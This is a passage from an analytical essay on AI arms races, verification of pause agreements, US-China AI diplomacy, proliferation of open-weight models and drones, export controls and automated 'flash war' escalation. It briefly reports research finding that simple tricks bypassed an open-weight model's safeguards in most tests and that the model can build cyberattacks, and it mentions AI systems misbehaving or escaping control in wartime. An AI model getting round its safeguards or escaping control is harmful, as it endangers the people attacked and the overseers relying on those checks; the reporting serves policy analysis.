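| Frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance (Δ = 0.2) | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage and greater uncertainty both make pausing easier. If one rival is ahead, it needs less trust to pause because it would probably still win, but the laggard is harder to persuade. The laggard joins a pause only if it thinks the catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in an even contest.

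Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that agreed, and accepted the 15 per cent figure, would pause whatever its rival did. But this result is sensitive to that figure, which Roussel and colleagues use for both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by it. A government that expected the same speed at a risk of just 1 per cent would join a rival's pause in an even contest only if the catastrophe were about 38 times as bad as winning is good.

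The pause in this game also demands less of states than a real moratorium would. A state that pauses keeps some chance of winning and takes no risk, and one of the two states always gets superintelligence. A real moratorium might postpone superintelligence indefinitely, since nobody knows how long it would take to remove the danger. A government that expects to win would therefore be harder to persuade.

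Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, with which two of the seven authors are affiliated, published the letter. The paper also cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of concern among researchers, voters and some officials. It is weaker evidence of concern in the two leaders who would have to agree to a pause, and Trump dismissed the danger in September 2026.

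### How soon cheating must come to light

Trust matters less if each side can verify that the other is keeping an agreement. The value of verification depends heavily on speed.

Suppose a state gets 3 in each period while both sides keep an agreement. If it cheats, it gets 4 in each period until its rival finds out. After that both race, and it gets 2 in each period for good. The state gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in all. Cheating for n periods is worth

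40 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ

If the rival takes six periods to detect cheating, cheating is worth 29.4, and the state does better by keeping the agreement. If detection takes seven periods, cheating is worth 30.4, more than keeping the agreement, so the agreement fails. If a period is three months, inspectors have to detect cheating within a year and a half for the agreement to hold.

With the same payoffs, inspectors need only an 11 per cent chance of catching the cheat in each period. The requirement is much stricter if the gain from cheating is larger. If a secret AI programme brought 10 in each period instead of 4, the rival would have to discover it after a single period, or have a 78 per cent chance of catching it in each one.

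These calculations assume that a state can still race after it discovers that its rival has cheated. If a few periods of secret work were enough for a decisive advantage, the discovery would come too late.

### Proving honesty without giving away secrets

The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016. Rivals could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) rejects the usual explanation that states fear secret cheating, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

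Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspectors could see any cheating but nothing else, however strong the temptation to cheat. Each side would notice a violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. The secrets that inspection exposes are therefore a bigger obstacle to a deal in this model than mistrust is.

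The historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its weaknesses. The naval powers could limit battleships because spies could check the numbers without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could count on its own. The INF treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, did include inspections, and the superpowers accepted them once they thought the risk to their secrets was small.

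Coe and Vaynman studied only a few cases, but the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. Other scholars have put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politicians object to a treaty mainly because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much. In a later book, Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval can help. When a change of leader or social unrest makes a rival harder to predict, states that used to rely on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while states that used to expect deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification.

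### Chips, data centres and weapon software

Large, slow and distinctive equipment should be the easiest to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material, which takes a few big plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, a small job that a state could hide at many military bases.

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, because few factories can make them and inspectors can count them. Counting them would reveal few new secrets, since satellites already show roughly how much computing power a country has. But the same chip can train both weapons software and a translation program. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma, in which states want to restrain a rival's military without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A cap on chips would therefore restrict hospitals and banks as well as armies.

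Data centres are harder to monitor. The biggest are visible from space, so rivals could enforce a limit on their size without entering them, as long as training large models still required big sites. But a ban on training certain models would require inspectors to know what the machines inside were computing. Those machines may also hold company secrets and finished models that a spy could copy. An inspector would also see how the site gets its power and cooling, which a saboteur needs to know. This makes it harder to combine inspections with deterrence by sabotage, since each visit could make the site easier to disable.

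Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a country less if private firms own the sites and a free press has already reported much of what inspectors could learn. By that standard, inspections would threaten the United States less than China, although an American company with the world's best model might disagree.

Weapon software is the hardest of all to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the INF treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful. Some researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods can't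 yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

A single software setting may determine whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire, and the owner could change it after the inspectors leave. An inspector who studied the code closely enough to be sure of the setting might also discover how to fool the drone.

### Which limits have lasted

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) draws several conditions for success from the history of arms control, and verification is only one of them. States must also want the limit, and whether they do depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. The line between what is allowed and what is forbidden has to be clear. States must be able to obey the rule in practice, and it helps if only a few of them have to agree.

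A weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban on it succeeds. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked very well, and most successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective. Attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed because the rules proved impractical in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth add that armies at war restrain themselves mainly because they fear retaliation in kind rather than world opinion.

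They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably impossible, but that narrower limits might work. The table applies their conditions to three proposals.

| Condition | People decide on nuclear use | Ban on autonomous weapons | Pause on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low for most states | High | Possibly decisive |
| Horror of the alternative | Very high | Disputed | Very high, if leaders believe in it |
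| Clear line | Fairly clear | Disputed | Unclear |
| Practical to obey | Yes | Hard when jamming cuts the link to an operator | Yes, but costly |
| Possible to verify | Hardly | Hardly | Partly, through chips and data centres |
| States needed | The nine nuclear powers | Dozens | Two at first, more later |

The prospects for keeping nuclear weapons under human control are good despite the lack of verification, because most governments have little reason to let a machine decide whether to launch them. A government that feared a disabling first strike might see more value in doing so, as the Soviet Union did with its dead hand system. The prospects for a ban on autonomous weapons look worst, since armies already find these weapons useful and many states can build them.

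### What governments have agreed so far

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two countries had never said this together before, as Biden's national security adviser pointed out in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

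The sentence is a political statement, not a treaty. It does not define human control or provide a way to verify it. It also leaves both sides free to use AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, and errors in the AI's output could mislead the person deciding.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.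 The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese state news agency kept calling it artificial intelligence.

The September agreement does not limit anyone's AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that it has no enforcement or verification and should not count as arms control. Lonergan prefers to judge it as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals, such as hotlines and notifications. Fujimoto and Benz think such measures may suit the present better than formal limits, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. Formal limits have also weakened, as New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

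An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, one country's AI system went out of control and disrupted a rival's networks, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the government receiving the call has to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call to gain time. The channel is therefore most useful to rivals who already have some reason to trust each other or some way to check what they are told.

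Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. The United States tightened its chip export controls the same week.

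*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Its effect depends largely on what "major" means. If it is enough for a general to order an offensive, even when thousands of drones then choose their own targets, neither army would have to change anything it does now. A stricter reading would rule out some autonomous weapons, but would require a kind of software inspection that nobody knows how to do.

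Talks among a much larger group of countries have moved more slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on binding rules, which the United States and Russia have resisted.

This record is roughly what Coe and Vaynman would predict. None of the agreements requires inspections or forces a state to give up a weapon it wants. A less flattering explanation, that leaders like to announce promises that require no sacrifice, fits equally well. In a trust dilemma even such promises can help, because two governments that both want restraint need to know each other's intentions. But a government that meant to race would sign them too, so a sceptical rival learns very little from them.

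### What a company can do alone

Companies can also hold back without waiting for a treaty. If one company delays a new model while its competitors carry on, the field will probably slow down very little. The delay could still show some willingness to give up an advantage for safety, which might make others readier to believe that the company would keep a joint agreement. But outsiders can do little to check how much work has stopped. The Chinese government may be especially hard to convince, since the state-run Global Times described Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 as an attempt to protect the American lead.

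### How cooperation could fail

**Secret breakout.** A state can keep to the letter of an agreement while preparing to break it. A moratorium on training very large models, for example, might still allow smaller experiments and theoretical work. Suppose that at first a state would need ten periods of secret training to gain a decisive advantage, and that inspectors would discover the project after six. The agreement is then fairly safe. If permitted research cuts the time needed to five periods, the state gains its advantage before inspectors discover the project. An agreement can therefore become less stable over time even if both sides have kept it, and its rules would have to tighten as training methods improved.

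**Outsiders.** If the United States and China agreed to hold back, other countries and companies would keep working. As these got closer to catching up, both leaders might feel they had to start again. Roussel and colleagues model a game with only two players, and they expect that adding more would make a pause rational under fewer conditions. The two countries could jointly try to restrain outsiders, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing would then need the cooperation of chipmakers and of many governments that had no part in the agreement and might want something in return.

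**Disputes over compliance.** Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Inspectors of AI could not be so reliable, because forbidden training and ordinary commercial computing use the same machines. Suppose that one state in ten cheats, and that inspections flag 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest states. More than a third of the states flagged would be honest. An agreement that ended whenever a state was flagged would not last long, but if governments learned to ignore these warnings, states could cheat safely.

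A state that is complying may also behave as though it were cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden its weapons in the past, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

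## What happens if military AI spreads to many states and armed groups

An agreement between two great powers gets harder to keep as more countries and armed groups acquire the technology it covers. That technology spreads through several channels, some of which provide software and others skill. For example, downloading a model doesn't provide people who know how to fight with it, and a veteran drone pilot usually doesn't bring software.

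### Models that people download, copy or steal

When a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run it indefinitely. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their findings. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

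Downloading a model does not provide the training data, methods or computing power used to build it, so whoever downloads it can adjust it but can't easily build its successor. The largest models also need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less.

A developer can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a more capable one. The new model learns much of what those answers show, but little about tasks the original refuses or is rarely asked to do. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did much worse than leading American models on difficult hacking tasks set by British and American government testers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, though a shortage of computing power could too.

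Anyone who steals a model's parameters gets an exact copy of the model, possibly one that its developer considered too dangerous to release, but not the engineers who made it. If the field keeps moving at its present speed, the stolen copy will be ordinary within a year or so, which is still long enough to do a lot of damage.

### Chips and rented computing

A country that buys advanced chips can train its own models and run them on a large scale, but it still needs data and expertise. Renting chips gives it less control, because they stay in somebody else's data centre and the owner can cut off access. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia processors abroad to get around American export limits.

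Armed groups have little use for thousands of data-centre chips, but a small chip can improve a weapon. Russia's Lancet attack drone carries an Nvidia Jetson, a small commercial computer that helps the drone recognise its target in the last stage of flight. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

### Commercial drones

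The best-known figures on criminal drone use come from Mexico, where authorities recorded 5 attacks with explosive drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Nearly all Mexican criminal groups now use drones, according to Fortune (2026). Brookings describes how these groups use them to attack rivals, security forces and whole communities.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The government began reporting these attacks only in 2021, so better counting may account for some of the rise. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a separate count based on ACLED, a database of political violence. That count links the Jalisco cartel to 42 drone attacks from 2021 to 2025, about 19 per cent of the total, which implies roughly 220 attacks overall. The official figures give 600 for the first two and a half of those years. ACLED relies heavily on news reports, so it probably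 misses many attacks in areas that are dangerous for journalists.

A commercial drone provides stable flight and a camera, but no warhead, little protection against jamming and usually no ability to choose a target. The Mexican army said in 2021 that the cartels' drones could carry only small charges, some taped on. DroneXL (2025) reports that the Jalisco cartel has also used agricultural drones, which lift much heavier loads. Injuries were few compared with the number of attacks. CBS News (2023) reports that improvised bombs of all kinds had wounded 42 soldiers, police and suspects so far that year. Even if drones caused all of these injuries, that would be about one for every six drone attacks, not counting deaths or injured civilians.

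### Fighters who learn in one war and teach in another

Military Times (2025) reported claims that some cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteer units to learn to fly first-person-view drones, which the pilot steers through a live camera. Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating. Such training can't explain the rise in attacks in Mexico up to 2023, which came before the reports.

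Ukraine is said to have sent about 150 such drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. The help apparently played only a modest part, because the group had been making its own drones since 2019. Iran learns from how Russia uses Iranian Shahed drones in Ukraine and applies the lessons to weapons it gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones.

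Veterans pass on practical knowledge that manuals rarely teach well, such as how to avoid jamming or combine drones with an infantry attack. Ukrainian forces also use AI. Their Avengers system searches drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and by 2025 some units had software that let one operator pick a target and a group of drones coordinate the strike. Kempkey and colleagues found no sign that fighters had carried AI like this to armed groups elsewhere, and conclude that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge". The cartel figures are therefore evidence of how quickly a cheap weapon can spread, but they provide very little evidence about the spread of AI.

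### Money and organisational change

Some military innovations spread within a few years and others hardly spread at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes the difference to how much an innovation costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. The cost is lower if civilian industry already makes the parts. New equipment is easy to absorb if soldiers can carry on much as before, but hard if an army must recruit different people, promote them for different skills or rethink its main task.

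Few countries operate aircraft carriers well, because carriers are expensive and a navy has to reorganise around them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but to adopt it an armed group has to change how it recruits and fights. Young groups took it up, while long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

The ratings in this table are a rough application of Horowitz's theory to drones and AI.

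| Capability | Cost | Organisational change | Likely adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few cheap attack drones | Hundreds of dollars each | Small | Almost anyone |
| A drone force like Ukraine's | Billions of dollars | Large | States at war or expecting one |
| AI-run command | Cheap software, costly sensors and networks | Very large | A few armed forces |

A gang can give a drone to one or two members without changing anything else. An army that uses AI to run command needs a constant supply of reliable data from units that may never have shared any, and its officers have to let software make decisions that used to be central to their jobs. Even if the army got the best model for free, it would still have most of this work to do.

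However, AI could make other weapons easier to adopt. A drone that steers itself through jamming needs a less skilled pilot, so its buyer depends less on veterans for training. Such software could spread much faster than trained people, because one person can copy it for thousands of others. Small groups also have fewer habits to change. A militia without trained planners might rely on a chatbot sooner than a professional army would, although the resulting plans could be very bad.

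### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether researchers are right to treat smaller wars as a much less important source of catastrophe than wars between great powers. By smaller wars they mean civil wars, proxy wars and any other conflict that is not directly between great powers. Their first model follows such a war step by step:

great-power wars per year = N × I × E × (1 − D)

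- **N** is the number of smaller wars in a year.
- **I** is the share that bring in great powers on opposite sides.
- **E** is the share of those in which the great powers come close to fighting each other.
- **D** is the share of these confrontations that they manage to defuse.

(Kempkey and colleagues label the result a probability, but a formula that includes the yearly number of wars gives an expected number of great-power wars.)

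They put no figures into the formula, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars, I is 10 per cent, E is 5 per cent, and D, the share of confrontations that the great powers defuse, is 90 per cent. The result is 0.03 great-power wars a year, or one every 33 years. If AI raised I to 15 per cent and E to 7.5 per cent, and reduced D to 80 per cent, the result would be 0.135 a year, or one every seven years or so. The drop in D alone would double the number of confrontations that end in war.

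AI could affect each of these numbers. Cheap, deniable drones make it easier for a great power to intervene, and an autonomous weapon might hit another power's troops by mistake. Fake videos could make it harder for governments to find out what happened. But AI could also improve early warning, and a great power that can deny involvement can back down more easily.

Kempkey and colleagues see the most acute danger in the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. In Sudan's civil war, at least six outside states support one side or the other. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China supported Pakistan, but the superpowers did not fight each other. Kempkey and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that India and Pakistan now have rival great powers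 behind them for the first time.

The Cold War is the main evidence against the model's gloomier versions, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If there were 50 such wars, the risk per war could still have been up to about 6 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes only just. They cite the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American early-warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. These false alarms show that nuclear forces were dangerous in themselves, but not that proxy wars increased the danger.

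Kempkey and colleagues' second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis leads to war, and then by a factor for the instability that smaller wars create, so a factor of 1.2 would mean a 20 per cent higher risk of great-power war. Smaller wars can raise this factor by breaking up alliances, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. They also serve as testing grounds for new weapons. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that this testing speeds up the development and spread of military AI, but leave open whether it makes great-power war more likely.

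#### Terrorism and loss of control

Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorist attacks by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm each success does. If all three rose by 20 per cent, the expected harm would rise by 73 per cent. War zones matter because about nine in ten terrorist attacks already happen in countries in conflict. The researchers think it likely that skills from these wars will make attacks more successful, and highly likely as AI advances. They don't expect the transfer of skills to inspire many more attempts.

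AI can also help a plotter directly by answering follow-up questions that would be risky to ask another person. Several attackers used it in 2025, including the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective. A plotter still has to get materials, build a device and avoid the police. A RAND study in 2024 found that AI gave no significant help with planning a biological attack, while another in 2025 found that newer models could guide people through technical steps in making a biological weapon.

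Kempkey and colleagues are least sure about loss of control. An army that is losing may deploy AI before testing it properly, or use it to replace missing officials and officers. If the system misbehaves, the fighting may keep inspectors from reaching it. But a desperate commander might prefer equipment he knows will work. The risk arises only if smaller states or armed groups get AI capable enough to escape control.

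#### Why there is no overall figure

Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can't compare it with the risk from smaller wars. When they call an increase in risk "highly likely", they mean they are confident there will be one, however small. They also don't model how the different routes affect each other. A drone tested in one war could make the next proxy war more dangerous, in which case separate estimates would be too low. But several routes involve the same spread of AI, so adding up their risks could count it more than once.

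They nevertheless conclude that the evidence poorly supports the idea that smaller wars matter much less. This goes further than their method allows, because that idea concerns the size of the risk, and a dozen plausible routes could still add up to very little risk. Their evidence justifies more research on smaller wars, but does not yet justify changing the ranking.

### Attempts to slow the spread

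The United States mainly tries to slow the spread of AI by controlling chip exports, but its policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 it eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie explains. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued guidance reminding sellers that sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches also need licences (BIS (2026)).

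A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, whether they are in one data centre or spread across linked ones.

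Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users. It also abolishes an export category for the parameters of advanced AI models, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

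Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so the rule could hamper Chinese developers considerably. It does much less to stop anyone from using a finished model, which takes far fewer chips, and it does not stop cartels from buying drones in shops.

The early evidence comes mostly from company insiders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay the model until 2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could be up to nine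 months behind. These forecasts date from the first days of the rule, and Z.ai was already falling behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect.

Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. The company says it matches models three or four times its size, so a chip shortage may encourage developers to use chips more efficiently.

The United States first restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. The best open-weight models, which are now Chinese, have stayed within months of the leading models.

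| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from Epoch AI, the later one from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The first two hacking figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the last comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The two groups use different tests, so the apparent rise after July may not be real.

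The true lag may be longer than some of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. No one can know how small the lag would have been without export controls. But a control that delays other countries by less than a year does little to keep a capability from them permanently.

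A head start of less than a year can still help if defenders are ready to use it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 had brought similar abilities to everyone within about five months, so the head start helped only where someone had fixed the software by then.

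Tighter controls on China could slow the spread of military AI to other states and armed groups, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. But if the controls widened the American lead, they could also increase the danger of war between the great powers, because China might be tempted to attack before it fell further behind.

### Would wider possession prevent wars?

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated a similar question in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer. He argued that even a few warheads that can survive an attack threaten more damage than any conquest is worth, and that a leader does not have to be wise to understand this.

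Sagan replied that the weapons are controlled by organisations, which make mistakes that no leader would choose. Military officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, and they may neglect dull but important work such as hiding missiles. Complicated systems also fail in ways that nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force rushed its new Minuteman missiles in Montana into service with only one control centre working and no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without permission.

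Waltz's supporters can fairly point out that there has been no nuclear war since 1945 and that no two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war. But India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, so having the weapons did not prevent fighting altogether. Accidents also become more likely as the number of owners grows. If each owner has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one that year is 9 per cent with nine owners and 39 per cent with fifty.

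Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main guide to military AI, partly because AI researchers already know the basics. They admit that no historical analogy fits perfectly, and this one doesn't fit in several ways. Waltz's argument depends on a threat so terrible that nobody tests it, but armies use drones every day. It also depends on knowing whom to punish. A missile can be traced to the country that fired it, but anyone could have used a downloaded model to attack a power grid. In the ACLED data on Mexico, unidentified groups carried out 136 of the roughly 220 drone attacks.

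Sagan's argument also needs changes to fit military AI, because a faulty drone usually kills far fewer people than a nuclear accident would, and armies can learn from many small failures. An accident between the forces of great powers could be far more dangerous, especially if machines respond before anyone can explain what happened.

Sagan's worries apply much better than Waltz's hopes to hacking tools and to drones held by gangs, since many of the owners are hard to identify and have no territory to threaten. Waltz's hopes apply better to small states facing invasion. Ukraine has used cheap drones and constant surveillance to inflict very heavy losses on massed tank attacks. A country that can do the same may deter an invader by making the attack likely to fail, without having to threaten the invader's cities.

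## How fighting between AI systems could start and escalate

People who warn of war between AI systems may mean any of three things. Drones, air defences and hacking programs might fight each other faster than anyone can follow. Two governments might each rely on an AI adviser in a crisis, while people still give the orders. Or rival superintelligences might compete for control, with governments as their allies or tools. Armies already use AI weapons and decision aids, but rival superintelligences are still hypothetical.

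### Machines that fire at each other

Automated combat runs in a loop. A sensor detects an object, and if software classifies it as a threat, a weapon responds. The other side's sensors detect that response, and its systems do the same.

Parts of this loop are old. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had air defences that can work automatically since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles can be too fast for people to stop. Once the crew of an American warship switches on the automatic mode, the ship finds and shoots down threats by itself. Armed forces have rarely used such modes in combat, and there have been accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile.

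Both aircraft were on the same side as the batteries, so nobody fired back. If one had belonged to a hostile neighbour with automatic defences of its own, the mistake could have started a battle.

Suppose each move in such a battle takes two seconds. A leader who needs ten minutes to learn what has happened, consult advisers and decide will have missed 300 moves. The damage by then depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose neither government wants to escalate, and both set their programs to match each attack with one of equal strength. If both programs overestimate the last attack by 10 per cent, each strike is 1.1 times as strong as the one before, and after a minute, or 30 moves, the strikes are 17 times as strong as the first. If both underestimate by 10 per cent instead, the strikes shrink to 4 per cent of their original strength over the same period.

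Two seconds is realistic for hacking and for air defence at close range, but too short for most of a war. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes to travel 200 kilometres, and armies run out of ammunition, so people would usually have some time to intervene between waves of physical attacks.

Computer networks impose far fewer delays. Scharre cites Conficker, a worm that began spreading across the internet in 2008. People wrote each of its several versions, so defenders were responding to human programmers. Malware that rewrote itself could adapt during an attack, and its makers might not know where it had spread. Scharre worries that attackers who tolerate risk will release such malware before cautious defenders trust AI to stop it.

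### The 2010 crash and the idea of a flash war

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators traced this "flash crash" partly to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts for an investment fund. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

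Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and the contracts' price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading in a single share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law considers these circuit breakers a promising model for military AI.

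Scharre uses the crash to explain what he calls a flash war, in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can control it. His think tank published a version of the warning that stressed the lack of a safeguard like the one markets have (CNAS, 2018). An exchange can pause a market because everybody trades through it, and it can cancel bad trades afterward. Two armies have no equivalent body to pause the fighting, and an air strike can't be undone.

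The comparison with trading programs shows that programs can produce a result nobody intended, even when each does what its owner asked. It is weaker evidence about how likely this is in war. Trading firms let their programs act alone thousands of times a second because each mistake usually costs little. Armies have more reason to be careful, and no flash war has ever happened.

In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes how the danger could spread from air defence to whole battlefields. Human commanders usually direct three to five units each, because nobody can manage a hundred at once. AI could coordinate thousands of drones, which would scatter and regroup in response to the enemy. People would set the goals and might change them later, but they couldn't direct the action. The Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui uses the term "singularity" for the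 point at which people can no longer keep up with the fighting. Scharre thinks it is probably decades away, if it comes at all. He worries most that leaders who chose to start such a war might be unable to end it.

### Why commanders might give up approval

Few officers want to let machines decide whether to fire. Senior American officers often say that people should stay "in the loop", although Scharre points out that this is not official US policy. They may change their minds if a rival's machines are winning because they fire without human approval.

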